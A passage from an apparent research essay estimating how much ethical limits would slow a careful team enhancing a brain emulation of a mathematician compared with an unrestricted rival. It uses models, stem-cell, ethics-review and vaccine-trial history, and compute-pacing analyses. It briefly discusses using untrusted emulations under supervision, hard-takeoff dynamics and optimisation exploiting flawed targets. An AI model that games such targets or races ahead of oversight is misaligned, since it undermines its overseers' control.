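Another drawback of guided search is that long tests slow it down, because each choice depends on earlier results. If a test takes 36 days, a hundred choices in a row take about ten years. The team could choose edits in batches, but then each choice would draw on fewer results. It could also learn from quicker measurements along the way. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) extends the method to experiments with several stages, where the program can use an intermediate result to choose the next step. For the mathematician, the intermediate results might come from a circuit model and a week of study.

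### Working out the effect of every setting at once

A blind search has to guess which way to change each setting. If a simulation consists of equations that the computer can differentiate, the team can instead calculate the gradient (the direction of steepest improvement). The computer runs the simulation forwards, compares the result with a target, and then goes backwards through every step to calculate how much each setting contributed to the error. Engineers use this procedure, called backpropagation, to train artificial neural networks.

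Until recently, simulators of realistic neurons couldn't compute the gradient for all their settings at once. Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) built one that can, called *Jaxley*. They simulated a fifth of a second of activity in 2,000 detailed neurons joined by a million synapses, which took 21 seconds on one graphics processor. Computing the gradient for all 3.2 million settings took 144 seconds. Estimating it by changing one setting at a time would have taken 3.2 million runs, or more than two years.

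The gradient method's advantage grows with the number of settings. When Deistler and colleagues fitted a single neuron with 19 settings to simulated data, the gradient method needed about a tenth as many simulations as a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best old ones, much as Shulman's loop does. With 1,390 settings, the gradient method found a good fit within 100 steps, while the genetic algorithm's error was still about a hundred times larger after 500. They also trained a network with more than 100,000 settings to recognise handwritten digits, and it identified 94 per cent correctly.

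This would greatly speed up enhancement. The earlier estimate for a blind search over a million settings was thousands of years, even for a team with 10,000 variants. In the Jaxley tests, computing a gradient took between 3 and 20 times as much computation as the simulation itself, however many settings there were. A team using gradients could work with a handful of variants, so a cap of 100 would hardly slow it down.

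But nobody can yet do this for the abilities that matter in a mathematician. Deistler and colleagues fitted recordings up to about a second long and say that longer ones are difficult, and six months is about 16 million seconds. Going backwards also requires the computer to store or recalculate every state the simulation passed through. A whole-brain simulation has 3 to 5 petabytes of state and takes 10,000 steps a second, so storing every state would take tens of thousands of petabytes for each second of thought. Like a blind search, the method can also get stuck at a poor solution that no small change improves.

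The gradient method also needs a numerical target, and it will exploit any flaw in that target. Deistler and colleagues used gradients to make tiny changes to a picture of a 6 until their network classified it as a 4. The same technique could find edits to the mathematician that raise her exam score without improving her mathematics.

Gradients are therefore more likely to help with parts of a brain than with a whole one. A team could tune a memory circuit until it held more items for longer, then try the result in a consenting emulation. Using the method on a whole person would raise an ethical problem, because Jaxley saves computer memory by storing only some of the intermediate states and rerunning parts of the simulation to recalculate the others. If Bostrom and Shulman are right that two runs contain twice as much experience as one, the person would live through the same moments repeatedly.

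### Small changes to one person

The team could also try an edit on one consenting emulation, observe its effects, and then switch the edit off. Because she serves as her own comparison, the team doesn't need many copies to average out differences between people.

Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues did something close to this with rats in *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* (2025). Electrodes stimulated part of each rat's brain while the rat worked out which of two rules would earn it a food pellet. The stimulation, which went on and off in blocks of one to nine trials, cut reaction times by about 59 milliseconds without reducing accuracy, and the effect vanished as soon as the current stopped. In a second experiment, a program adjusted the current after every trial. In five days it found settings for six rats that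 worked about as well as a standard setting the laboratory had chosen after months of testing by hand.

The program had only one setting to adjust and optimized only for speed. In most of the rats, the current that gave the fastest responses slightly reduced accuracy, while a somewhat weaker current improved both speed and accuracy. An enhancement team would therefore need to measure more than the score it was trying to raise. Linssen and Koene's list of tests would help, since it includes mental flexibility, language, social understanding and memories of the person's own life.

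The method could be very quick. If each trial of an edit takes ten five-minute blocks, half with the edit on and half with it off, one subject could test 48 edits in a 40-hour week, and a hundred subjects could test 4,800. For subjects running at five times human speed, that week takes less than a day and a half of real time. In that time, a capped team could try nearly half as many edits as the unrestricted team tries in a 36-day round.

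It works only for edits that act immediately and have little lasting effect, such as one that imitates a mild stimulant. The benefits of an edit that changes how she learns will appear slowly, and switching it off won't remove what she has learned in the meantime. Even short edits may have lingering effects. Dastin-van Rijn and colleagues saw none in the rats, but similar experiments on humans have found that stimulation in one trial can affect the next.

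The team could avoid such carry-over by restoring a backup before each test, but this is harder to justify ethically than switching off the edit, because it erases the subject's memory of the test. When an edit is switched off, she carries on with her memories intact and can say what it was like, much as a patient can after coming off a drug. A subject could reasonably agree to lose five minutes hundreds of times, but losing six months raises the same objections as deleting a variant who has lived that long. A cautious team would restore backups only for short tests, and would otherwise switch off the edit and accept some carry-over. If the edited subject objects to going back, the team would have to treat her like any other variant who withdraws consent.

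### Learning from people with bodies

Some evidence about edits doesn't require emulations. Each common gene variant is in effect an edit that millions of people already carry, and most of those people are healthy. Linssen and Koene mention a variant of COMT, a gene whose product breaks down dopamine at the front of the brain. The variant leaves more dopamine available and is associated with better working memory. An engineer could imitate it by slowing the corresponding reaction in the emulation, with some confidence that the resulting mind would be healthy. The gain would probably be small, as it is for nearly every gene known to affect intelligence.

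Volunteers can also supply the data for prediction. For *Personalized home based neurostimulation via AI optimization augments sustained attention* (2025), Cohen Kadosh, Ciobotaru and colleagues posted brain stimulators to 103 people, who wore them at home during an attention task that involved spotting aircraft on a collision course. A program used data from 290 sessions to learn which strength of current to recommend, based on a person's head size and their performance without stimulation. The researchers then tested the recommended current against a standard current and fake stimulation in a new group. Overall, the stimulation made no detectable difference. People who started with below-average scores improved, and the personalised current helped them most, but the better performers gained nothing.

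Splitting a small group in two after finding no overall effect gives only weak evidence. If the pattern is real, though, it is bad news for a programme that starts with a gifted mathematician, and it resembles the drug trial in which good performers tended to get worse. Ciobotaru, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to help teachers stop brooding about work, and built their model from 399 sessions with 67 people (*Feasibility and Effectiveness of Personalized Home‐Based Neurostimulation for Teachers Experiencing Work‐Related Rumination*). Researchers can evidently collect a few hundred results of this kind with full consent and without hurting anyone.

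These studies run at human speed, and they can't test an edit that has no biological equivalent. But they can start now. If the first human emulation is decades away, researchers could have many mild, well-tested changes ready when the programme begins.

### Unenhanced emulations as researchers

A team could also use emulations as scientists without altering their brains. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, argues that faithful emulations could do anything a human development team could, and a hundred times faster on hardware a hundred times better. He worries mainly that the first productive emulations may be damaged or altered people whom nobody can trust, and that a company or country that waits for better ones could lose "an enormous competitive advantage". He suggests having the untrusted emulations work on making trustworthy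 ones under human supervision, which would slow them down but might still speed up the research a lot.

The careful team is better placed because it starts with a faithful copy of a willing volunteer. But the 2026 cost estimates leave much less room for speed than Shulman assumed. At five times human speed and $40,000 an hour, each hour of an emulation's thinking costs $8,000, and AI systems could probably do most of the work for a tiny fraction of that. The emulated researchers would also be people with moral claims of their own, and under a strict cap each of them might take the place of a test subject. Faster researchers also couldn't shorten a test that takes six subjective months.

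Emulated scientists who tried mild edits on themselves might still be worth the money, because they could describe changes that no test would detect.

### The other team can do all this too

The unrestricted team can use all of these methods too. It can screen edits on circuits, predict which will work, compute gradients and read the same medical journals, and then run 10,000 variants as well. According to this objection, careful methods speed up both teams without narrowing the gap between them.

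Not every extra trial is worth as much as the last. Adesiji and colleagues found that the benefit of guided search peaks at around 10 to 20 experiments per setting and then declines, because a team that will sample most of the possibilities anyway gains little from choosing their order carefully. Prediction therefore tends to help most when trials are scarce.

The best-of-n model gives a similar result. The table shows how many rounds a team with 100 variants needs to match each round by a team with 10,000. It assumes that prediction helps as much as having six times as many variants, since sixfold was the median saving in the laboratory comparisons.

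| Average harm from an edit (standard deviations) | Neither team predicts | Both teams predict | Only the larger team predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 23 | 7 | 34 |

When both teams predict equally well, the gap narrows in every row, and it narrows most where it was widest. If good edits are extremely rare, a team with 100 variants usually finds none, so anything that improves its chances makes a large difference. It makes less difference to the other team, which was already finding some in every round.

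Good circuit models would narrow the gap further, as long as the ethical limits don't apply to circuits. A million models, each a hundredth the size of a brain, would fit on the same hardware as 10,000 emulations, so either team could run them before its main test. If circuit scores correlate at 0.5 with effects in the whole brain, and each team then tests as many of the best edits as it can on whole people, the gap in the top row falls from 1.5 to 1.1. In the bottom row it falls from 23 to 1.5, or to 2.5 if the correlation is only 0.3.

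Gradients could remove most of the remaining slowdown, though brute force would still have some use. When Deistler and colleagues fitted their models to recordings from real neurons, ten attempts from different starting points gave only a rough match, and a close match took 1,000 attempts in parallel. At that point, a genetic algorithm running in parallel did about as well. If gradients ever worked on whole brains, the unrestricted team could likewise use its extra variants to run more attempts in parallel.

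The last column of the table shows the bad case for the restrained team. Predictions need data, and when improvements are rare, most of the data comes from failures. *Garbage in, garbage out* describes two attempts to predict which compounds would block an enzyme of the virus that causes COVID-19. The second attempt, which used 160 known compounds instead of 84, predicted much better. Its data was also more reliable, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the larger number of compounds.

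If guided search needs 10 to 20 results per setting to be most useful, a problem with five settings takes 50 to 100 results, which a capped team can collect in one round. A problem with 1,000 settings takes 10,000 to 20,000 results. The unrestricted team would have them after one or two rounds, while the capped team would need 100 to 200 rounds, or about 10 to 20 years.

Tests on circuits and volunteers, along with short reversible trials, could supply many of the missing results without harming anyone. But they can't show how an edit affects a whole mind over six months. The restrained team can learn that only from its own variants, and after fifty rounds it would have 5,000 such results, compared with its rival's 500,000.

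## What restrictions on research have cost in other sciences

The speed gaps calculated so far come from simple models, which nobody can test until there are emulations to enhance. But other sciences have worked under ethical limits for decades, and researchers have measured how much some of those limits slowed the work.

How much a restriction slows research depends heavily on what it takes away. Scientists who lose a funder can look for another, and those who must wait for approval can apply early, but those who lose a method need a substitute, which may not exist. A cap on copies and a ban on risky edits would both take away methods, so the cases in which scientists lost a method matter most for the careful emulation team.

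### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. In 1998, James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin became the first to isolate them from human embryos, a process that destroys the embryo. In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research on existing cell lines (cultures that keep renewing themselves), but not the creation of new lines or research on them. States, companies and charities could still pay for both.

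Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much the policy set back American science. They took 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted how many later papers by American and by foreign authors cited them. A falling American share would have proved little by itself, because other countries were catching up in most sciences, so they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. That field had its breakthrough in the same year, was also strongest in the US, and was unaffected by the policy.

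American stem-cell research fell 35 to 40 per cent short of the level expected from a comparison with RNA interference research. The shortfall was 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007, though in 2007 alone it was too small to detect.

Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Rich universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006, though its scientists had to keep this work physically separate from anything federally funded. State funding can't explain the start of the recovery, because little of it had arrived by then. The number of American papers with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

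Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers on these cells from 1999 to 2010 and, in contrast, found no significant overall effect on American research. The US share was 34 per cent, the same as in RNA interference and higher than its 29 per cent share of other stem-cell research. The two results are fairly easy to reconcile. Only 42 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so a slump in 2002 and 2003 hardly shows in the total, and Vakili and colleagues did find an early lag. The two teams also counted different things, since a paper can cite the early discoveries without using the cells. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also reports no lasting decline, but a possible short delay after 2001. The policy probably slowed American scientists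 for a few years without ending their lead.

Work on deriving new cell lines, which the policy targeted, was set back more. In *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, Moon and Cho (2014) found that the US share of papers on derivation fell from 25 per cent in 1998–2001 to 14 per cent in 2002–2005, then rose to 27 per cent in 2006–2008. Over the first two periods, the US share of research on how the cells develop rose. The numbers are tiny, with only five American papers on derivation in 2002–2005, four of which had foreign co-authors. But new lines were needed, because only 21 of the 78 approved ones turned out to be suitable for research.

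Some countries restricted the research itself and not just its funding. Vakili and colleagues put ten countries in this group, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan. Together they produced only 11 per cent of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 per cent of its other stem-cell papers. The laws may not explain the whole difference, since a country whose scientists and voters dislike embryo research would probably do less of it even without them. Still, these laws are a closer parallel to the emulation programme than the American policy is, because a rich donor could pay the careful team's storage bill but couldn't raise its cap on copies.

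Scientists eventually found a substitute for embryonic stem cells. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like them, and in 2007 it did the same with human cells. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) has now asked for comments on whether such cells could replace embryonic ones in their remaining uses. But Yamanaka chose which genes to try partly by looking at which ones were active in embryonic stem cells, so the substitute depended on knowledge from the cells it was meant to replace, although much of that knowledge came from mice.

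### Waiting for an ethics board

In the US, most medical research on people needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks the risks and the consent procedure. A board can reject a study or demand changes, but researchers usually measure the delay that review causes. A trial at 200 hospitals may need approval from 200 local boards, unless the hospitals agree to rely on a central one.

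Goyal, Schibler and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance During the Start-up*, examined approval times at 2,225 sites in nine trials of heart and related treatments. Approval took a median of 78 days with a central board and 165 days with a local one. The whole start-up, from receiving the final plan to enrolling the first patient, took 199 days with a central board and 287 with a local one. The comparison was not randomized, so the sites that used central boards may have been quicker at everything.

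Ethics review probably caused less of the delay than these numbers suggest. Sites usually worked on the ethics review and the contract at the same time, and contracts took a median of 143 days. About half of the sites signed the contract first and then typically waited another 30 days for approval, while the other half got approval first and typically waited another 46 days for the contract. Abolishing ethics review would have saved no time at the sites that were left waiting for the contract, except where the hospital had put off its contract work until approval.

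SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on research with human subjects, made a similar point when NIH proposed to require a single ethics board for the multi-site studies it funds. It noted that pharmacies, radiation safety offices and billing departments also have to approve a study, and thought a requirement premature. NIH introduced the rule anyway, in 2018. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 workshop where people who run ethics reviews said that many hospitals were still doing their own review alongside the official one. Research teams also had to coordinate all the hospitals, often without the staff or training to do it. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* (2023) reports that in one study with 85 sites, approval took longest at the sites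 that used the standard agreement for relying on an outside board.

Hospitals can move faster in an emergency. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the online system for these agreements handled more than 300 studies, and Harvard Catalyst's *The Essentials of Single IRB Review* gives a median of eight days to settle which institutions would rely on another's review. That figure does not include the time for the review itself.

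The US health department argues in *Operation Trialblazer* (2026) that ethics approval, contracts and other requirements can delay an early drug trial by up to 13 months. In Australia, a trial can begin less than 70 days after researchers submit the final plan. The department wants to cut regulation, so it has a reason to choose striking figures. Australian trials need ethics approval too, which suggests that much of the American delay comes from how hospitals organise the work rather than from protecting patients.

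An emulation programme with one site and one board would avoid most of this, but it would go back to its board far more often, because each round has new edits, whereas a heart trial gives the same treatment for years. Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *IRB Quarter 3 (Q3) Dashboard* (2025) reports that the median time to approve a change to an existing study was 42 days if it needed the full committee and six days if it qualified for a quicker review. Since a full committee review would typically outlast a 36-day round, the team would want the board to approve general rules for choosing edits instead of judging each batch.

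### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a field trial of a vaccine, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo, then wait for enough of them to catch the disease in daily life. In a challenge trial, they vaccinate a much smaller group and deliberately expose everyone to the infection, and can have an answer within weeks. A rule against infecting people therefore slows vaccine testing but doesn't prevent it, because researchers can still run field trials.

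1DaySooner found 38,000 volunteers in 166 countries for Covid-19 challenge trials, according to AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials*, but the first trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The Actuary Magazine's *Human Challenge Studies* argues that such trials could have brought the American vaccine launch forward from December to August 2020 and saved at least 200,000 to 300,000 lives. Counting from January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, the vaccines would then have taken seven months instead of eleven, which means they took about 1.6 times as long without the trials.

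A challenge trial would probably have saved less than four months. Before a challenge trial can test a vaccine, researchers have to produce a standard batch of the virus and find a dose that infects people reliably without making them seriously ill. AI Impacts suggests estimating the time saved by assuming this preparation could have been complete by July 2020. If the trial then took two months, it would have finished in September, about two months before the first field trials reported their results. The gap would then be about 1.2. A challenge trial also includes too few people to reveal rare side effects, so researchers would still have needed a larger safety trial.

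The gap was also small because Covid-19 was spreading fast in late 2020, and field trials finish sooner when more people catch the disease. For a rare disease, a field trial might take years or never produce an answer, so deliberately infecting people would have a much larger advantage. Similarly, a capped team searching for edits falls furthest behind when useful edits are rare.

Challenge studies were also less useful for Covid-19 than many people had hoped, because the virus kept changing (The Conversation, *Human challenge studies*).

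People were willing to consent in 2020, so a grade 1 programme, which mainly requires consent and welfare checks, could have used many of those 38,000 volunteers. Grade 3 forbids exposing people to serious risk just to learn something, so it would have ruled them out unless the risk was low. Any lives lost to the delay would result from the stricter standard, which is a fair objection to grade 3, at least when the people taking the risk understand it and the research is urgent.

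### Doing without animals

Drug companies have usually tested new small-molecule drugs on two species of animal before giving them to people. They can now replace some of these tests with computer models or organ chips, small devices that use living human cells to imitate part of an organ such as the liver. This is much like testing an edit on a model of a brain circuit before trying it on a whole person.

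In December 2025 the FDA, which regulates medicines in the US, published draft guidance that would reduce animal testing for monoclonal antibodies, a type of drug whose development can use hundreds of animals. It published further drafts in March 2026, on using new methods in place of animals, and in May 2026, on certain cancer drugs. HHS believes companies could save 6 to 12 months by preparing only the data that an early trial needs, but this is a forecast and includes time saved by leaving out unnecessary manufacturing data.

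If the forecast is even partly right, sparing the animals would speed research up, giving a speed gap below 1. This can happen when a test takes a long time and reveals little. HHS mentions drugs that people have already taken, drugs from a well-understood class, and types of drug for which animal studies are known to be uninformative. An edit that imitates a common gene variant would be a good candidate for lighter testing on the same grounds, but an edit with no biological equivalent would not. The FDA also plans to consider whether the people at risk are healthy volunteers or patients with a life-threatening disease. The emulated mathematician starts out healthy, so by this reasoning her edits would need especially thorough testing.

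A substitute test can miss something. If an organ chip fails to detect that a drug is poisonous, the drug may next be tested on a human volunteer. The search for antibacterial drugs has already shown that a cheaper and faster test can be a poor replacement.

In January 2026, NIH announced that it would stop supporting research that uses human fetal tissue. It described organoids (small clumps of lab-grown tissue), tissue chips and computer models as robust alternatives. NIH was defending its own decision, so its claim is much weaker evidence than a trial of chips and animals on drugs whose effects in people are already known. Even a very good liver chip would be little evidence about enhancement. A drug that poisons the liver usually harms its cells directly, so a small sample of cells may be enough to detect the harm, but an edit that damages an emulated mathematician's judgement might leave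 every circuit looking normal.

### How large the delays were

The table shows these cases as rough differences in research speed. The stem cell figure is based on the assumption that a field producing 40 per cent less research takes 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 times, as long to reach the same point. These figures are only illustrations, because the number of papers is a loose measure of progress.

| Restriction | What researchers lost | Rough speed gap | Whether it shrank |
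|---|---|---|---|
| US funding limit on embryonic stem cells | A funder | 1.5 to 1.7 on average, 2.4 in 2002–2003 | Yes, and by 2007 it was undetectable |
| National limits on embryonic stem-cell research | Some or all of a method | About 2.5 | Unclear |
| Local instead of central ethics review | Time | 1.4 for the start-up, 1.05 for a trial lasting five years | Partly, as more sites used central boards |
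| No challenge trials of the first Covid-19 vaccines | A method | 1.2 to 1.6 | Field trials finished first |
| Fewer animal tests for new drugs | A test that regulators used to expect | Possibly below 1 | Too early to measure |

Most of the gaps in the table are below 2, and the largest are about 2.5. They are close to the factor of 1.5 from the simplest model of a cap on copies, but the agreement may be a coincidence. All of them are far below the factor of 23 from the model in which useful edits are extremely rare.

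The best-documented gap, in American stem-cell research, took about six years to close. An unrestricted team could complete fifty 36-day rounds in about five years, so a careful team that adapted at the same pace as the stem-cell scientists would still be adjusting when its rival finished. The careful team's best chance is to prepare in advance, which most American stem-cell scientists could not do because the policy surprised them.

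That surprise is one reason the stem-cell figures may exaggerate how much ethical limits slow research. American output was already 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001, although Bush did not announce the policy until August and new projects take at least six months to produce papers. Furman and colleagues think that uncertainty about future funding, which began with the 2000 election, may have discouraged research as much as the policy did. A programme with clear rules from the start would avoid that uncertainty, as well as many of the contracts, duplicate reviews and separate laboratories that slowed medical researchers without protecting anyone.

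The figures could also be too low. American scientists recovered partly by working with colleagues in countries with looser rules, and everyone could read what those colleagues published. A careful emulation team might have no such partners. Its rival might keep its results secret, and if the rival did publish, the team would have to decide whether to use data from experiments it considered wrong.

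The less restricted side of each comparison also had limits. Stem-cell scientists in countries with looser rules still needed consent from embryo donors, and challenge trials use willing volunteers. The table therefore shows the effect of adding one more limit to research that already had many. It can't show how fast medicine would advance if doctors could experiment on anyone they liked, which is closer to the situation of an unrestricted emulation team.

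Copying makes the difference larger still. A medical researcher who ignored every rule would still have to find patients, and no two of them would be alike. With emulations, a researcher could run a million copies of one mind, give each a different treatment, and start again the next month from the copy that did best. In all of the cases above, researchers who followed the rules did roughly as many experiments as those with fewer rules to follow. If one project were limited to 100 copies while a rival used 10,000, the rival could test a hundred times as many treatments in every round, and no science has yet worked under a restriction like that.

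## Adding the costs into one estimate

Ethical limits can take up a share of the careful team's hardware, add a fixed wait to every round, or cap the number of variants it can try. These effects change in very different ways as computers improve. The calculations below are illustrative, and most of their inputs are guesses, but they show which guesses matter.

### Losing a share of the hardware

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman sketched a model of a project whose researchers are themselves emulations. It has three quantities. Knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people have spent on improving the design of emulations. Hardware, h, is how much computing the project has. Efficiency, e, is how many emulated researchers one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as knowledge grows. The project gains knowledge at the rate

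ds/dt = h × e(s)

If each researcher needs ten units of hardware, a project with 1,000 units can run 100 researchers and gain 100 researcher-years of knowledge per year. If that knowledge halves the hardware each researcher needs, the project can run 200 researchers on the same 1,000 units.

Shulman's model is about designing better emulation software, which isn't quite the same as making a mind more able. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought the two were closely connected. In the 2008 debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he argued that anyone who could make emulations a thousand times cheaper to run without driving them insane could also upgrade them.

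Suppose ethical limits use a fixed share t of the hardware, perhaps to monitor welfare and run failed variants slowly. The restrained team then gains knowledge at the rate (1 − t) × h × e(s). It is slower by the same factor at every level of knowledge, so it takes 1 ÷ (1 − t) times as long to reach any milestone. If t is 30 per cent, a milestone that would have taken 12 months takes about 17.

This ratio doesn't depend on how efficiency rises with knowledge. Hanson expects easy gains that soon run out, while Shulman thinks each advance could speed up the next until progress becomes explosive. They would disagree about whether a milestone takes one year or fifty, but losing 30 per cent of the hardware multiplies either figure by 1.4. If human scientists or AI systems do part of the research, the delay is smaller, because the limits don't slow their work.

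Shulman wrote that with much less hardware, self-improvement would "slow to a crawl", and that with ten times more it would explode. In his equation, the amount of hardware changes only how fast self-improvement proceeds. With a tenth of the hardware, progress that would have taken ten months takes a little over eight years.

### When the hardware keeps growing

Shulman held hardware fixed in the short run. Over several years it would probably grow, so losing a share of it would delay a team much less. In his model, reaching a given level of knowledge takes a fixed total amount of computing, however the team spreads it over time. If a team can use only half its hardware, and hardware doubles every nine months, then after nine months it can use as much as its rival had at the start. From then on it follows roughly the same path as its rival, nine months behind.

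In general, the delay approaches

doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − t))

This is about half a doubling time for a loss of 30 per cent, one doubling time for a loss of 50 per cent, and 3.3 doubling times for a loss of 90 per cent.

You's analysis shows that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is doubling every nine months. A team with a fixed budget would gain only from better chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows that performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. This is faster than the 30 per cent a year assumed so far. The table shows how long a team that loses half its hardware would take under each assumption.

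| Unrestricted team's time | Hardware never grows | Hardware doubles every 9 months | Fixed budget, improving chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 1 year 6 months | 1 year 9 months |
| 2 years | 4 years | 2 years 8 months | 3 years 1 month |
| 5 years | 10 years | 5 years 9 months | 6 years 7 months |

With fixed hardware, the speed gap is a factor of 2, however long the project takes. With hardware that doubles every nine months, the gap falls from a factor of 1.5 for a one-year project to less than 1.2 for a five-year one.

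A recent estimate for AI research roughly agrees with this rule. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power to make models more capable. In their example, a company now uses 64 per cent. Going from 64 to 15 per cent loses about two doublings. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, or one doubling every six months, so the rule gives a delay of about a year. Larsen and Dean also estimate that their cap would add a year before AI research by AI systems becomes explosive. The match may be partly luck, since they were not modelling this company.

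The rule covers a one-time loss. If restraint scared off investors and slowed the yearly growth of the team's hardware, the delay would keep getting longer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) studies this kind of slowdown in AI, measuring progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of task length.

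### How far behind on a given date

A delay of five months sounds modest, but it can leave one team far less capable than the other on the day the first one finishes. Take again the 30 per cent loss with fixed hardware, which turned 12 months into 17:

- If efficiency has stopped rising, knowledge grows at a steady rate. At 12 months, the restrained team has gained 70 per cent as much as its rival.
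- If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. Suppose the unrestricted team's knowledge doubles every month. After a year it has doubled 12 times and the restrained team's only 8.4 times, so the unrestricted team knows 12 times as much.
- If efficiency rises with the square of knowledge, the equation makes the unrestricted team's knowledge infinite at 12 months. No real project could do that, but it could improve extremely fast for a while. At that moment the restrained team knows only 3.3 times as much as when it started.

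The speed gap is 1.4 in all three, so it is a poor measure of danger if being ahead on a particular day matters, as it might in a war. It is a better measure for predicting when a mathematician's emulation can prove a certain theorem.

Shulman and Hanson disagreed about whether the leader's advantage would keep growing. Hanson said that being good at making emulations doesn't necessarily make a firm good at making cheaper ones, and that anyone with money can invest in research. Shulman replied that if only one firm knew how to make cost-effective emulations, it would get a vastly higher return on its research spending than anyone else. James Miller, an economist, pointed out that a lagging firm could borrow as much as it needed if lenders expected it to make a profit eventually. Shulman answered that such borrowing requires contracts that courts can enforce, and he doubted that governments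 would leave such a technology in private hands.

### Waits that take a fixed time

Reviews take time rather than hardware. If a two-week review stops all other work, it adds 8 per cent to the length of a six-month round and doubles that of a two-week one. Faster computers increase the proportional delay because they shorten the tests but not the committee's review.

Work can sometimes continue during a pause, however. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) modelled a rule under which an AI company must wait before using each new model for research on better ones. A 14-day wait delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The company makes many improvements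 in a row in these scenarios, but the total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits because its researchers can keep using the older model. Lifland also found that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

Fifty two-week reviews would add almost two years to the emulation team's work if everyone waited for each one. The team could meanwhile try edits on circuits or study earlier results, but it couldn't start full tests on the next generation until the board had approved the winner, so it would probably lose more time than an AI company does.

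elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, prefer to combine a limit on research computing with a waiting period, because the limit slows progress immediately while the wait has longer-term benefits. Their aim is to slow AI down. A team that wants to protect its subjects at the least cost in speed should avoid unnecessary waits most of all when its rounds are short.

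### Three cases

The three cases below assume ten-week rounds, each followed by a two-week review during which other work stops. At five times human speed, each variant gets nearly a subjective year of testing per round. The review makes every round 1.2 times as long. Both teams have the same hardware, test without error, and build on the best variant in each round.

In the first case, runs are so expensive that both teams can afford only 20 copies. Running that many would take 400,000 chips and cost about $7 billion a year at 2026 prices. A cap of 100 copies makes no difference, so the teams need the same number of rounds and the gap is 1.2. It stays at 1.2 even if most edits do harm, because the harm slows both teams equally.

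In the other two cases, runs are cheap enough for the unrestricted team to test 10,000 variants, while the restrained team is capped at 100. In the best-of-n model, the restrained team needs 1.54 times as many rounds if edits are neutral on average, and the gap is about 1.8. If the average edit is harmful by two standard deviations of the edits' effects, the restrained team needs 3.55 times as many rounds, and the gap is about 4.3.

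| Case | Variants in each round (restrained / unrestricted) | Rounds needed | Length of round | Speed gap | Time to match 50 unrestricted rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly runs | 20 / 20 | × 1 | × 1.2 | 1.2 | 11.5 years |
| Cheap runs, neutral edits | 100 / 10,000 | × 1.54 | × 1.2 | 1.8 | 18 years |
| Cheap runs, harmful edits | 100 / 10,000 | × 3.55 | × 1.2 | 4.3 | 41 years |

The unrestricted team takes 9.6 years to complete its 50 rounds in each case, but it achieves a good deal less improvement with 20 variants than with 10,000.

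The assumption that runs are costly is realistic for 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, enough for 75 emulations. Meta's Hyperion site might have room for 185 by January 2028. For $7 billion a year to pay for 10,000 copies instead of 20, computing would have to become 500 times cheaper. That would take about 16 years if the amount of computing a dollar buys kept growing by 49 per cent a year, and nearly 24 years at 30 per cent. The first human emulation may well be further off than that, so the two cheap-run cases are probably the better guide to the programme.

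A cap also keeps the restrained team from benefiting as hardware grows, because the team is not allowed to use the extra machines for more variants. A team that only loses a share of its hardware makes up the loss as the total grows.

The assumption of equal hardware may be wrong too. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the US has a large enough lead in AI computing power, with about nine times as much as China, to slow its AI development. A careful emulation team with nine times its rival's hardware could waste up to eight ninths of it and still keep up. The extra hardware wouldn't get the team around a cap on variants, but the team could test each variant more thoroughly and try far more edits on circuits.

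### Stricter and looser limits

The table applies the three grades of restraint to the same cases.

| Limits accepted | Costly runs | Cheap runs, neutral edits | Cheap runs, harmful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 (consent and welfare checks, no cap) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Grade 2 with a cap of 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
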